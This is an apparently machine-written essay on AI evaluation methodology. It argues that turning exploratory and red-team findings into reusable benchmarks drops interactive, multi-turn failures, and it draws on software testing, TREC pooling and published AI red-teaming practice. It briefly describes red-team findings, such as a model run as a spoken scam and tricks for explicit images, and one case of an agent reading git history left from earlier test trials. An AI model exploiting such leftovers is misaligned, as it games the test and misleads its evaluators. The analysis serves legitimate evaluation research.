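# What Is Lost When Exploratory AI Testing Is Turned into Reusable Benchmarks

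## Exploratory testing, benchmarks and regression tests

In exploratory testing, the tester chooses each probe based on what the system has just done, in order to find failures nobody knows about yet. With a chatbot or other language model assistant, this mostly means talking to it, noticing something odd in a reply and testing it further. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators run on many systems to compare their scores. A regression suite is a set of tests that a system already passes, which its developers rerun after each change to see whether something has broken.

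People reach for these tools with different questions in mind. An explorer wants to know what is wrong that nobody has noticed, while a developer with a regression suite wants to know whether the things that worked last week still work. Someone with a benchmark wants to know which of several systems does better. But material passes from one tool to another. A failure that turns up in a conversation today can become a test item tomorrow, and developers usually want it to, since otherwise the fault may creep back. That step, turning a failure found in exploratory testing into an item that anyone can run again, is conversion. It is easy enough when the failure is a wrong answer to a single question. It is much harder for an interactive failure, one that occurs only because of earlier turns, accumulated context or the reactions of a user or environment. (A turn here means one user message and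 the reply to it.)

### Origins in software testing

The term "exploratory testing" comes from Cem Kaner, who used it in a 1988 textbook on software testing, according to *History of Definitions of ET* (Bach, 2015). James Bach, a testing consultant, later helped to define it. In 2001, both held that an exploratory tester controls the design of the tests while running them and uses the results to design better ones, but only Kaner added that the tester need not produce materials that would let others reuse the tests. Under his definition, converting the tests into a reusable form is a separate job that takes extra work. Under the longer definition that Kaner and others worked out in 2006, the tester learns, designs tests, runs them and interprets the results in parallel. Whoever writes a fixed test item decides the design and most of the interpretation before anyone runs it.

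Kaner argued against relying on such items by comparing software with factory production. In a keynote that year, *The Nature of Exploratory Testing* (2006), he argued that a fixed script suits a production line, where the design is settled, the risks are familiar and each copy may have its own defect. In software every copy has the same defects, and the tester's job is to find new errors in the design.

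His example is an interactive failure in the Telenova office telephone of 1984, which could hold ten calls at once and kept a record of each on a stack, a simple list in memory. Checking the stack whenever a call came or went took too much time, so the programmers dropped the checks, made room for twenty records and reset the stack to zero whenever it ought to have been empty. A stockbroker's office then reported that its phones crashed, often at the busiest hours. Every function worked on its own, and the team had tested every line and branch of the code. The phone crashed only when a particular error kept letting records pile up until there were twenty-one. In the laboratory, nobody could get past ten records without already knowing what the error was.

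Telenova responded with a simulator that fed the system long random chains of events, while probes inside the program logged anything suspicious. Programmers and testers investigated each message and then shifted the simulator to another group of features. Kaner counts this as exploratory testing even though a machine generated the events, because people used the results of each round to direct the next. This single anecdote from an advocate's slides shows that a product can pass a test of every part and still fail on a sequence of events, but not how common such faults are.

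Boris Beizer, another writer on software testing, described a "pesticide paradox" in a 1990 passage, which textarcana reproduced in *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out* (2011). Every method of preventing or finding bugs, he argued, leaves behind subtler bugs that the method cannot catch. He concluded that test suites wear out, because programmers hear about their bugs, change their habits and stop making those particular mistakes. As the software improves in this way, the suite loses its power to find what is still wrong.

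### The same distinction for AI systems

In January 2026 Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gave a version of this for agents, AI systems that use tools and act over many steps. An eval, short for evaluation, is a test of an AI system. In this scheme, capability evals should start at a low pass rate, on tasks the agent struggles with, so that the team has something to work towards. Regression evals should pass nearly 100% of the time, so that any drop is a warning. Once a team has launched and tuned an agent, capability evals with high pass rates can "graduate" into the regression suite, where they measure whether the agent still does the tasks reliably rather than whether it can do them at all.

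Neither kind is exploratory. A capability eval starts from a weakness that somebody has already seen, or at least imagined. Work on AI safety makes a similar distinction. Its red teams act as attackers or ordinary users and try to get harmful behaviour out of a system. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described this work as a hard exploration problem. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) insist in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that red teaming is a different activity from safety benchmarking, because benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm". For instance, because the newest models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots, their team at Microsoft considered how somebody could misuse such a model, and connected one to speech software to see how it could run a spoken scam from end to end. People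 can build a probe to measure the new harm only after work of that kind, and that is when conversion into a benchmark begins.

### The case for reuse

Bach, who is critical of repeating tests, has also written a good short defence of it. *Reasons to Repeat Tests*, on the website of his company, Satisfice, begins by comparing the search for bugs to the search for mines, because someone who walks the same path every time will not find many. It then gives ten reasons to repeat tests anyway, several of which apply more strongly to AI systems than to ordinary software.

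The most obvious reason to turn exploratory tests into benchmarks is to compare systems. When two testers explore two assistants, they have different conversations, and nobody can tell how much of the difference in their findings comes from the testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, therefore recommends that scoring criteria and graders always be comparable across systems. (A grader is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether an output passes.) It is less strict about prompts, because a wording that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do.

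Bach's "intermittence" matters even more, because a language model can answer the same message well one day and badly the next. An explorer who sees one bad reply cannot tell whether the failure occurs in one conversation in a hundred or in every other one. Testers can find out by running a fixed item repeatedly. Repeated runs also show how hard it is for a system to be reliable. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of single attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

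Automated testing is also cheaper than having people read transcripts. An automated suite can run on every change to the code, over thousands of tasks and with no risk to real users, whereas human reviewers get tired and check some areas more thoroughly than others. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Regression tests are also useful because a product built on another company's model can get worse even when its owners change nothing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) points out that the model's provider may release a new version, or the documents that the assistant consults may change, with no visible change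 to the product's own code. A team with a regression suite can catch the decline at the next run instead of waiting for complaints.

Bach adds that nobody can repeat a test in every respect. He once met a bug that depended on sunlight striking the sensor in a computer mouse. Repeating a test therefore means repeating "some part of a test that matters", and when a conversation is turned into a reusable test, it is hard to know which part matters.

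### One failure stored in four forms

In a constructed example, a tester asks an assistant to help plan a two-night work retreat for twelve people. At turn two she says the total must be no more than £3,000, and the assistant agrees. At turn five it suggests a lakeside house for £1,900, and at turn six she says she loves it. She adds a cook for £850 at turn seven and a minibus for £600 at turn eight. At turn nine she asks for a final list to book from. The assistant writes a tidy list that totals £3,350 and does not mention the limit.

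The tester knows that the assistant failed but not why. The spending limit may have been too far back in the conversation, or it may have mattered that the costs arrived one at a time. The assistant may have stuck to the house because it had proposed it, or it may have taken her enthusiasm at turn six as permission to spend. It is simple to write a pass rule that requires the reply either to stay within £3,000 or to say plainly that the plan exceeds it. Storing the conversation that leads up to that reply is less simple, and evaluators have four main ways to do it.

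| Form | What evaluators store | Who writes the earlier replies | Can the user's side react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated prompt | One message containing all the facts | Nobody, as there are none | No |
| Frozen history | Eight full turns and the ninth user message | The model the tester was using | No |
| Replayed user turns | The nine user messages | The tested model | No |
| Simulated user | A description of the user, her aims and what she reveals when | The tested model | Yes |

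A restated prompt takes the least work. The evaluator puts the whole brief into one message (twelve people, two nights, a £3,000 ceiling, and the chosen house, cook and minibus) and asks for the booking list. The request still conflicts with the budget, every system gets the same words, and one reply is enough to judge the result. But the prompt removes every cause the tester suspected. The limit appears a line or two above the request, the costs arrive together, and the assistant has made no earlier suggestion that it might stick to. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations in which the user's requirements build up or change, collapses conversations into single prompts in this way as a diagnostic. If a model fails in conversation but passes on the single prompt, it can do the task, and the conversation caused the failure. Removing the suspected causes is useful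 for that diagnosis, but it makes the prompt a poor regression test for the tester's finding, because the assistant could pass it for years while still overspending at turn nine of the conversation.

With a frozen history, the tested model receives the original transcript, including the original assistant's replies, and writes only the ninth reply. This preserves how far back the limit was stated, the piecemeal costs and the user's delight with the house. Every system gets the same input, and there is still just one reply to grade. However, because another model wrote the first eight replies, the test does not show what the tested model would have done in those turns. It might have proposed a cheaper house, or remarked after the cook that only £250 remained. The item now measures whether a model notices a mistake already under way, which is worth knowing but is quite different from what the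 tester found. It also cannot detect a model that would have gone wrong in a different way at turn four.

When evaluators replay user turns, they send the nine stored messages in order, whatever the tested model answers. The model's own replies stay in the conversation, so it can get into trouble or avoid it. But the user's messages don't adapt to those replies. If the model suggests a hotel in town at turn five, the user still goes on to praise a lakeside house that the model never mentioned. If the model asks, after the turn about the cook, whether the £3,000 limit still holds, the user responds by requesting a minibus. The further the model's replies stray from the original ones, the less sense the conversation makes, so the same messages can amount to quite different tests.

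Only a simulated user can respond to what the tested model does. A second language model plays the tester from a written scenario, answering questions and objecting when the assistant goes wrong. Anthropic notes that evals of conversational agents often need such a second model, and points to τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, which simulate customers of shops and airlines. However, the test is no longer exactly repeatable, because the conversation can differ between runs. In one run, the simulated user may remind the assistant of the limit and so prevent the failure. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem. A simulator left to itself could drift from its scenario or disclose facts at the wrong moment, while a pure script could not adapt. In their design, fixed rules decide what the user does next, and the language model only interprets the replies and words the user's messages. The scenario's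 author still has to guess what mattered about the original tester. If the tester's enthusiasm caused the failure but the scenario leaves it out, the failure may never recur.

A multi-turn benchmark is therefore not necessarily interactive. Chen and colleagues class the well-known multi-turn benchmarks MT-Bench and MultiChallenge as not reactive, and τ²-bench as reactive. The researchers have their own benchmark to promote, but anyone can check the classification against how each test runs.

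### Three distortions

Some findings never become test items, and the finished suite's scores don't show what its builders left out. The budget failure was easy to turn into an item because a program can add up prices. If the same tester had noticed that the assistant grew more flattering whenever she sounded pleased, she would have had a real finding but no obvious pass rule, and a busy team might well have left it in her notes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a decision to automate grading can create "selection pressure" towards whatever a machine can readily score.

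Findings that do become benchmark items can change in the process, making the failure easier or harder to avoid. A restated prompt will tend to make the budget failure easier to avoid, while a frozen history may make it harder because a careful model has to continue from a careless one's choices.

Even a faithful test item can become less informative over time. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high and so close together that it no longer separates them. A saturated benchmark is no longer useful, though a score near 100% is normal for a regression suite. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants, in the data a model was trained on or can look up during the test. It can raise a score without any of the improvement that Beizer had in mind. NIST has tried to guard against contamination with a programme that scores models on data that is new to them,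 as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Each distortion requires different evidence. To find omissions, someone has to compare the testers' notes with the finished suite. To detect changes made in conversion, evaluators can run the same scenario on the same model in both forms. To detect the effects of age, they need scores over time or newly written items of the same kind. A high score alone is compatible with all three distortions, and with a fault that the developers have properly repaired.

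## Theory: how choosing tests for reuse can bias them

### The selection formula

Omission is the easiest distortion to put into numbers. Suppose testers have piled up a collection of findings, and a share *p* of them are interactive. The rest are self-contained, meaning that a single message is enough to bring out the failure. Whoever builds the benchmark keeps each interactive finding with probability *a* and each self-contained finding with probability *b*. The interactive share of the finished benchmark is then

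*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

With 100 findings, *p* = 0.4, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8, the builder keeps 8 of the 40 interactive findings and 48 of the 60 self-contained ones. Interactive failures therefore fall from 40% of the findings to about 14% of the benchmark (8 of 56 items). This can happen without any intent to exclude them, because they take longer to write up or are harder to grade.

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects the mix. If a builder keeps one in twenty findings of each kind, interactive failures still make up about 40% of what remains.

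The system the testers used failed on all 100 findings, by definition. Suppose a different model fails 30% of the interactive cases and 5% of the self-contained ones. On the testers' original mix, it fails 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15% of the time. On the benchmark, where one item in seven is interactive, it fails about 8.6% of the time. This drop comes entirely from the change in mix, so it would occur even if every item were a faithful copy of what the tester saw and nothing had leaked into the model's training data.

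The change in the mix of tests can also reverse a comparison between models or lead developers to fix the wrong problem. The figures below, like those above, are invented.

| Model | Interactive cases failed | Self-contained cases failed | Failure rate on original mix | Failure rate on benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 30% | 5% | 15% | 8.6% |
| Second model | 15% | 10% | 12% | 10.7% |
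| First model with interactive failures halved | 15% | 5% | 9% | 6.4% |
| First model with self-contained failures halved | 30% | 2.5% | 13.5% | 6.4% |

The second model beats the first on the original mix but loses to it on the benchmark. This reversal can happen only when the models have different strengths, since a model that does better on both kinds of case comes out ahead in any mix. The last two rows compare the options for a developer with time for only one repair. Halving the interactive failures helps four times as much as halving the self-contained ones on the original mix, but the two repairs help equally on the benchmark. A team that tunes to the same benchmark release after release will keep undervaluing repairs to interactive failures.

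Evaluators can correct much of this bias by reporting the two failure rates separately and weighting them by *p*. But a 30% failure rate on eight interactive items is only two or three failures, too few to estimate the rate precisely, and if *a* is zero there is no interactive failure rate to weight. The correction also works only if the eight interactive items the builder kept resemble the 32 that were dropped. If the builder kept the short and simple ones, the model may fail far fewer than 30% of them.

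### Where the numbers would come from

All this follows from the arithmetic, but builders rarely record the real values of *a* and *b*. To do so, they would have to count the findings they discarded.

One early project left a written rule for choosing tests, along with some counts. Around 1990, research groups funded by DARPA, the US military research agency, were building systems to answer spoken questions about flights. *Developing an Evaluation Methodology for Spoken Language Systems*, by Bates, Boisen and Makhoul, describes how the groups agreed on a common test. They recorded people planning trips by talking to a system with a human "wizard" behind it, then kept only "Class A" queries. The rule excluded queries that were ambiguous, unanswerable or dependent on context, such as "Which of those flights are non-stop?" It also excluded queries from people who were plainly trying to break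 the system, which would now count as red teaming. The organisers chose this rule because a program could mark only answers that were unambiguously right or wrong. The first test, in June 1990, had 90 queries. Bates and colleagues listed extended dialogues among the things it did not adequately measure.

Dahl, Bates and colleagues, in *Expanding the Scope of the ATIS Task*, sorted the test data for December 1993 into 448 queries that made sense alone, 325 that depended on context and 192 that nobody could evaluate. The Class A rule would have removed the context-dependent queries, which were 42% of the usable ones. By then the organisers had readmitted such queries, first as linked pairs in 1991 and then as whole dialogues in 1992. The 42% is not an estimate of *p*, because these were ordinary queries rather than failures. Context-dependent queries made up 25% of those from Carnegie Mellon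 and 43% of those from the research institute SRI, a difference that Dahl and colleagues attributed largely to the different scenarios each site used. The interactive share of a collection of AI failures must likewise depend on who was testing and what they were looking for.

The argument is weaker in one respect, because exploratory testers go where they expect trouble and their findings are not a random sample of what happens to users. If only a tenth of users' situations were interactive, the first model in the table would fail 7.5% of the time in use, and the benchmark's 8.6% would be closer to that rate than the testers' 15%. The formula shows that keeping tests selectively changes the mix, but judging whether the new mix represents ordinary use less accurately requires data about use, which neither the testers nor the benchmark can supply.

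This uncertainty hardly matters for a regression suite, which only has to catch known faults. If *a* = 0.2, the suite has no test for 32 of the 40 interactive faults its owners once knew about.

### A stored history belongs to the model that wrote it

A builder who kept every interactive finding would still face the separate problem of how to store the conversations. Each message in a conversation depends on the ones before it, so by the ninth turn the model is responding to a history that it partly wrote. Two models that start with the same user and the same request can therefore end up in quite different conversations. If the benchmark uses a frozen history, the tested model has to continue a conversation that another model partly wrote.

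Bates and colleagues had already noticed that the users' questions in their recordings depended on how much the wizard's system showed on the screen. When its list of flights gave arrival times and meals, nobody needed to ask when a flight got in or whether it included lunch.

The argument can be stated exactly. For a given kind of user, let P(h | B) be the chance that model B arrives at history h, and let F(h, B) be the chance that it fails on its next reply from there. Its failure rate in live conversation is the sum over all possible histories:

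Σ P(h | B) × F(h, B)

If evaluators record the histories with model A and then test model B on them, they estimate something else:

Σ P(h | A) × F(h, B)

Recording more conversations with model A makes this estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to B's live failure rate.

In the retreat example from the previous section, suppose model A lets the plan exceed £3,000 by turn eight in 60% of conversations, and in half of those it fails to mention the overspend in the final list. Model B lets the plan exceed the limit in only 10% of conversations, but fails to mention the overspend in 80% of those. If neither model fails when the plan is within budget, A fails in 30% of live conversations and B in 8%. The evaluators then freeze A's overspent conversations and test both models on the final reply. A fails in 50% of them and B in 80%, so A scores better on the test, although it fails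 nearly four times as often in live conversations.

Small departures from the stored conversation add up over many turns. If, for illustration, a model has a 10% chance at each turn of saying something that would change what a sensible user says next, it has only a 43% chance of still being on the stored path after eight turns. The true figure must vary a good deal between an assistant that fills in booking forms and one that gives advice about divorce. The problem disappears if two models tend to produce similar histories, or if the chance of failure is about the same whatever came before. Interactive failures depend by definition on what came before, so for them the problem disappears only if the models produce similar histories.

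A stored history can also be unrealistically free of errors. *ReCoVR* (2026), a paper on finding videos through dialogue, points out that scoring a system turn by turn on static data assumes every earlier turn went perfectly, so errors never carry over. The size of this effect has to be measured by experiment. In conversational question answering, *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021) found that scores based on stored histories did not reflect how systems performed with people.

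### Reusable tests in information retrieval

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, worked on reusing tests long before chatbots existed. Their standard tool, the test collection, consists of a set of documents, a set of topics someone might search for, and judgments of which documents are relevant to which topics. These fixed judgments take the place of a live searcher, and making them takes the most work. TREC-8, a well-known collection from 1999, has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, so judging every document for every topic would have required about 26 million judgments.

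TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference that NIST has run since 1992, gets round this by pooling. Many research groups run their search systems on each topic. The organisers merge the top results from each run, perhaps the first 100 documents, into a pool, and people judge every document in it. The organisers assume that any document outside the pool is irrelevant. For TREC-8, pooling reduced the work to 86,830 judgments.

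Assuming that unjudged documents are irrelevant can unfairly lower the score of a system tested later. Suppose a new system returns ten documents for a topic. The judges had marked four of them relevant and three irrelevant, and had never seen the other three. If two of those three are relevant, the system scores four out of ten when it should score six. A system whose results went into the pool avoids this problem because the judges looked at its top documents. Retrieval researchers call a collection reusable if it is fair to systems whose results were not used to build it.

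Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, examined whether the TREC results were trustworthy, using a test that later researchers named "leave out uniques". The test deletes the relevant documents that only one contributing system found, then rescores that system as if it had not contributed to the pool. A large drop means that systems evaluated after the pool was built risk being scored too low. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, give his average differences as 0.5% for one collection and 2.2% for another, no more than the change from using a different set of judges. Zobel concluded that comparisons between systems looked reliable, but that the pools had probably missed many relevant documents.

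Buckley and colleagues then came across a collection that did badly. It held just over a million news articles, and 50 runs contributed to its pool. Most systems search mainly for the words in a topic's title, but a run from Buckley's own company built its queries from articles that judges had marked relevant in an older collection. Of the 2,750 documents this run put into the pool, 405 were relevant and came from no other run. Without those 405, the run's score fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202. The next largest fall was 12%.

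This happened because a bigger collection contains more articles with the title words in them, and the pool took only the top 55 articles from each run. Those articles filled the pool and left little room for relevant articles that used other words. The organisers had expected the variety of the runs to prevent this. Something similar could happen to a benchmark builder who has room for 200 items and a long backlog of single prompts that a program can grade. Those prompts could fill the benchmark and leave out conversations without anyone deciding to exclude them.

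Buckley and colleagues also explain that the test cannot detect bias in the pool, however severe, if every contributing system searches in much the same way, because removing any one of them then changes little. They suspected that two collections of 25 million web pages had this problem, but they had only circumstantial evidence because no run had searched differently enough to reveal it.

The best counterevidence comes from Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* They ran three neural search models on the 1999 TREC-8 collection, which predates models of that kind. These models, two newly run conventional baselines and some old runs that had never contributed to the pool retrieved 3,842 unjudged documents, of which judges found only 158 relevant. The researchers then ranked all 134 runs with the old judgments and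 again with the enlarged set. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was above 0.99, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings through 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. They add that this does not rule out unfair scores for some future "magical" system.

Another part of their study is more relevant to exploratory testing. Some of the original runs were "manual", meaning that a person had done anything from adjusting the query to working interactively with a search system. These runs had found 1,131 relevant documents that no automatic run had contributed. When Voorhees and colleagues tried to rebuild the pool without human help, the automatic systems, including neural ones, recovered fewer than 100 of them. Yet the ranking of the runs barely changed (tau was at least 0.98). The manual runs had been so far ahead that they still led on the remaining documents, and the automatic runs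 lost little because they had mostly never found the missing ones. A test can therefore lose most of what only people could find and still rank systems in nearly the same order. That is good enough for anyone who needs only the ranking, but a stable ranking is not evidence that the test is complete.

TREC-8 was an unusually expensive collection. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues, 2020) tested much shallower pools, made from only the top ten results of conventional systems, by using them to rank neural systems. On the main score, agreement with the ranking from the full pool was mediocre, at 0.68 for whole documents and 0.57 for passages. On a score that counts only the first relevant result, there was no agreement. Pools made from neural systems gave closer agreement. However, only 11 of the 38 document-search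 systems were conventional, so the conventional pools drew on about half a dozen systems and the neural pools on about twice as many. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from the small size of the pools rather than the kind of system in them, as Yilmaz and colleagues partly concede.

Conversational search is the closest case to AI assistants. In *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025) removed one team's contributions at a time from two collections of conversations. The missing team's systems returned more unjudged passages at later turns, as one would expect if systems drift apart. The researchers conclude that such collections become less reusable at deeper turns, but their own rankings do not support this. Most of the extra passages were irrelevant, and the rankings with and without the team's judgments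 agreed better at later turns, though perhaps only because all the systems did worse there and so had fewer relevant passages to lose. The conversations were also prepared in advance, so the study could not show how far the systems would have drifted if each had written its own side.

### How far the analogy holds

Benchmark builders could use the same method by removing every item that came from one tester, or from one source model, and measuring how far the scores and rankings move. The method would still have the weakness that Buckley found, since a team whose testers all work in single prompts would pass easily. According to Soboroff (2007), in *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments*, a collection may not be reusable because it has too few judgments or because its judgments are biased. In the selection formula, these problems correspond to low keep rates and unequal keep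 rates. To measure both, TREC judged a random sample of documents alongside the usual pool in 2006. A benchmark builder could likewise convert a random sample of findings, including any that are awkward to convert, and compare it with the rest.

But missing items bias scores in opposite directions in the two cases. In a retrieval collection, an unjudged document counts against the system that returns it, so Buckley and colleagues argue that if a new method beats the old results even on a biased collection, the improvement is real. In a benchmark made of failures, a missing item counts in the system's favour, because any failure it would have revealed goes uncounted. Good scores are therefore the ones to distrust. Retrieval researchers also mostly want to know which system is better, and an incomplete list is often enough for that. A company deciding whether an assistant is safe to release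 needs to know how often it fails, or whether it ever fails in a certain way, and a correct ranking provides neither.

The analogy is weakest for stored conversations. A document stays the same whichever system retrieves it, so researchers can repair a gap years later, as the judges of those 3,842 documents did. Other repairs take less work. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, leave unjudged passages out of the scoring so that new systems are not penalised for retrieving them. Abbasiantaeb and Azzopardi (2024), in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, had language models judge the missing passages, and found that this could strongly favour or penalise a new system, depending on the language model. None of these repairs would help with a stored conversation, because the conversation that the new model would have had does not exist until somebody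 runs it.

TREC's track for conversational assistants added its first interactive task in 2025 because, as *CFDA & CLIP at TREC iKAT 2025* (2025) explains, static data doesn't capture how well a system adapts to unpredictable users. In the 2026 task, which Hui, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *RALI@iKAT 2026*, each system talks to the same simulated user over several sessions and keeps its own record of what that user has said. The conversation history can therefore differ between systems, and the fairness of the comparison depends on how closely the simulated user behaves like a real one.

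## How benchmark builders turn findings into test items

AI companies and benchmark builders rarely publish the counts needed to calculate the keep rates in the selection formula, but many publish their rules for writing or selecting test items. Most of these rules exist for good reasons, and several make it harder to keep a failure that depends on context.

### From testers' notes to automated tests

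OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that red teaming by people takes a lot of time and money, so the company tries to turn the testers' data into safety tests that it can repeat quickly and cheaply.

The conversion begins while the testers are still testing, because OpenAI usually asks them to record findings in a set format. A typical entry contains a prompt and the model's output, or a whole conversation, along with a category, a risk rating and notes on how the tester chose the rating. These entries are easy to add to an existing test suite. In the retreat example, the tester could paste in all nine turns, but her suspicion that her own enthusiasm caused the overspending would be recorded only if she thought to write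 it down. Ahmad and colleagues expect the documentation will have to change to capture longer conversations and systems that use tools. They also note that testers are encouraged to explore when they use a chat window, while a data-labelling screen directs them to set tasks and produces more structured data.

After a campaign ends, OpenAI's staff decide which examples an existing policy covers and whether the model broke it. Where no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave. A finding could drop out at this stage because nobody can decide what the model should have done. Ahmad and colleagues add in a footnote that a single reply does not always show whether a policy is working, since the company may enforce it by monitoring use or acting against accounts. A test that sends one message to the model cannot check that kind of enforcement.

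The clearest example of conversion that Ahmad and colleagues give is DALL-E 3. Testers found weaknesses in three areas: images that could spread misinformation, tricks for getting sexually explicit images, and pictures of self-harm. OpenAI then built automated tests for "selected subdomains", using GPT-4 to write many more prompts based on the testers' prompts. In DALL-E 3, a language model turns the user's request into instructions for the image generator. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model refused each forbidden request or rewrote it enough to make it acceptable. The classifier judged text before any image existed, so it would have missed a harmful image that came from harmless-looking instructions. Ahmad and colleagues do not say which subdomains OpenAI left out, or why.

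For GPT-4, OpenAI built a test from the idea behind a finding instead of from the tester's prompts. Testers discovered that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which writes data as a string of ordinary characters. OpenAI then measured whether the model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it. This test involved an exchange between two models, so conversion may have made this finding more interactive. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it replied. OpenAI built a test that detects any departure from the preset voice, a criterion that applies however long the conversation has been.

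Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a similar process. Experts first write down a threat and probe the model for it ad hoc. As they learn what works, they standardise their inputs, and a language model then generates hundreds or thousands of variations. Anthropic used this method for tests on national security and election integrity.

Generated variations cover more cases than any team of testers could, but they also repeat the form of their seeds. If the seeds are single messages, a thousand variations will probably be single messages too, and a handful of conversations in the same suite will hardly affect the score. If a tester's fourth message worked only because it responded to something in the model's third reply, rewording the fourth message a thousand times would not restore that reply.

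### Rules for writing a good item

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, including failures that users report, and gives rules for making each task reliable.

One rule is that two experts working separately should agree on whether an answer passes. If they would not, part of any difference in scores is noise. The budget failure meets this standard easily. The assistant's growing flattery might not, because one expert could see flattery where another saw good manners. Letting both read the whole conversation would help, so the rule allows long conversations, but it tends to exclude failures that consist of a gradual change in tone or that matter only for a particular kind of user.

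Another rule is that every task should have a reference solution, a known output that passes all the graders. This shows that the task is possible and that the graders work. For a restated prompt or a frozen history, the builder can write one good reply. In a live conversation, each reply depends on the earlier ones, so the builder would need an entire successful conversation, and even that would show only one of many ways to succeed. Builders who are short of time therefore have a reason to choose tasks that test a single reply.

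But the same rule can also protect difficult findings. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. A conversation that every current model fails would produce the same result, and a builder without a reference solution might delete it as faulty.

Anthropic also wants every trial to start from a clean environment. Leftover files or exhausted memory can make many trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. Leftovers can also give the agent an unfair advantage, as they did in some internal tests where Claude read the git history (the record of changes to the code) from earlier trials.

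However, some failures happen only after a system has accumulated state from earlier use. Kaner's office telephone crashed for this reason, and a laboratory that reset the phone before every call would never have seen the crash. An AI assistant with long-term memory could fail in the same way by relying on a mistaken note it saved a week earlier. Builders can reproduce such a failure in a test item by saving the accumulated state and restoring it before each trial. To do that, they have to know which part of the state mattered, and the tester may not have found out.

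The guide advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find good methods that the test's designer did not think of. Anthropic does not apply this advice literally. Its sample test for a refund request checks that the refund went through, but also requires certain steps, limits the conversation to ten turns and has a language model judge whether the agent showed empathy. A test that graded only the result would pass an assistant that made the right booking after asking the customer for the same details four times.

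One of the rules encourages builders to consider context. Anthropic advises them to test both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. For web search in its chatbot, the team wrote some queries that required a search, such as one about the weather, and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A builder who applied this to the retreat example would need a second conversation in which the customer really had agreed to spend more, and would have to work out what distinguished the two.

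### Filtering real conversations

Benchmarks built from chat logs provide the clearest examples of filtering, with item counts before and after. These logs record ordinary use rather than red-team findings, but the builders also had to choose a few hundred reusable items from many conversations. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from prompts typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

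| | WildBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 1,000,000 conversations | 200,000 prompts |
| Limit on length | Five turns | One turn |
| Language | English only | English only |
| Also removed | Toxic conversations, very short or long messages, near-duplicates, all but the last conversation from each device | Duplicates, personal information, offensive content |
| Difficulty or quality | Dropped if three models all rated the task easy | Kept if a model found at least six of seven qualities, such as specificity |
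| Final size | 1,024 tasks | 500 prompts |

The nine-turn retreat conversation would exceed both length limits. Lin and colleagues explain their limit by saying that conversations of more than five turns tend to cover several topics, which makes a task less coherent. Li and colleagues list the lack of multi-turn tests among Arena-Hard's limitations and attribute this to a shortage of multi-turn data in crowdsourced collections. But their procedure removed the multi-turn conversations from the pool, so a shortage cannot be the whole explanation.

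These limits are rare cases where the keep rate is known. Arena-Hard kept no multi-turn conversations. WildBench kept none longer than five turns, and its keep rate for the rest is unknown because Lin and colleagues do not say how many conversations each filter removed. Many of the longer conversations must have been ordinary rather than interactive failures, but the limit also excluded any failure that needed a sixth turn to appear.

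WildBench keeps some context. Over 20% of its conversations have multiple turns, and the tested model sees up to four earlier turns. Lin and colleagues describe this history as static.

Other filters remove context in less obvious ways. Keeping only the last conversation from each device makes the tasks more varied, but it discards the earlier conversations when a user returned to the same problem day after day. The toxicity filter suits a benchmark of capability, which is what Lin and colleagues wanted, but it excludes the safety failures in the conversations it removes. Arena-Hard's specificity criterion favours prompts that ask for a well-defined, unambiguous output. A vague request would lose a point, even though it could test whether the assistant asks what the user means before doing anything.

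Li and colleagues have good evidence that this sort of filtering works for their purpose, which is comparing models. They applied the same procedure to 150,000 WildChat queries to build a benchmark of 250 prompts, and compared it with 250 prompts picked at random. The filtered set separated 86.7% of model pairs with confidence, against 75.6% for the random set. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.915 with the ranking from human votes, against 0.455 for the random set.

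But that is evidence about ranking. As with TREC-8, a benchmark could rank systems well and still have lost whole classes of failure.

### HarmBench's criteria

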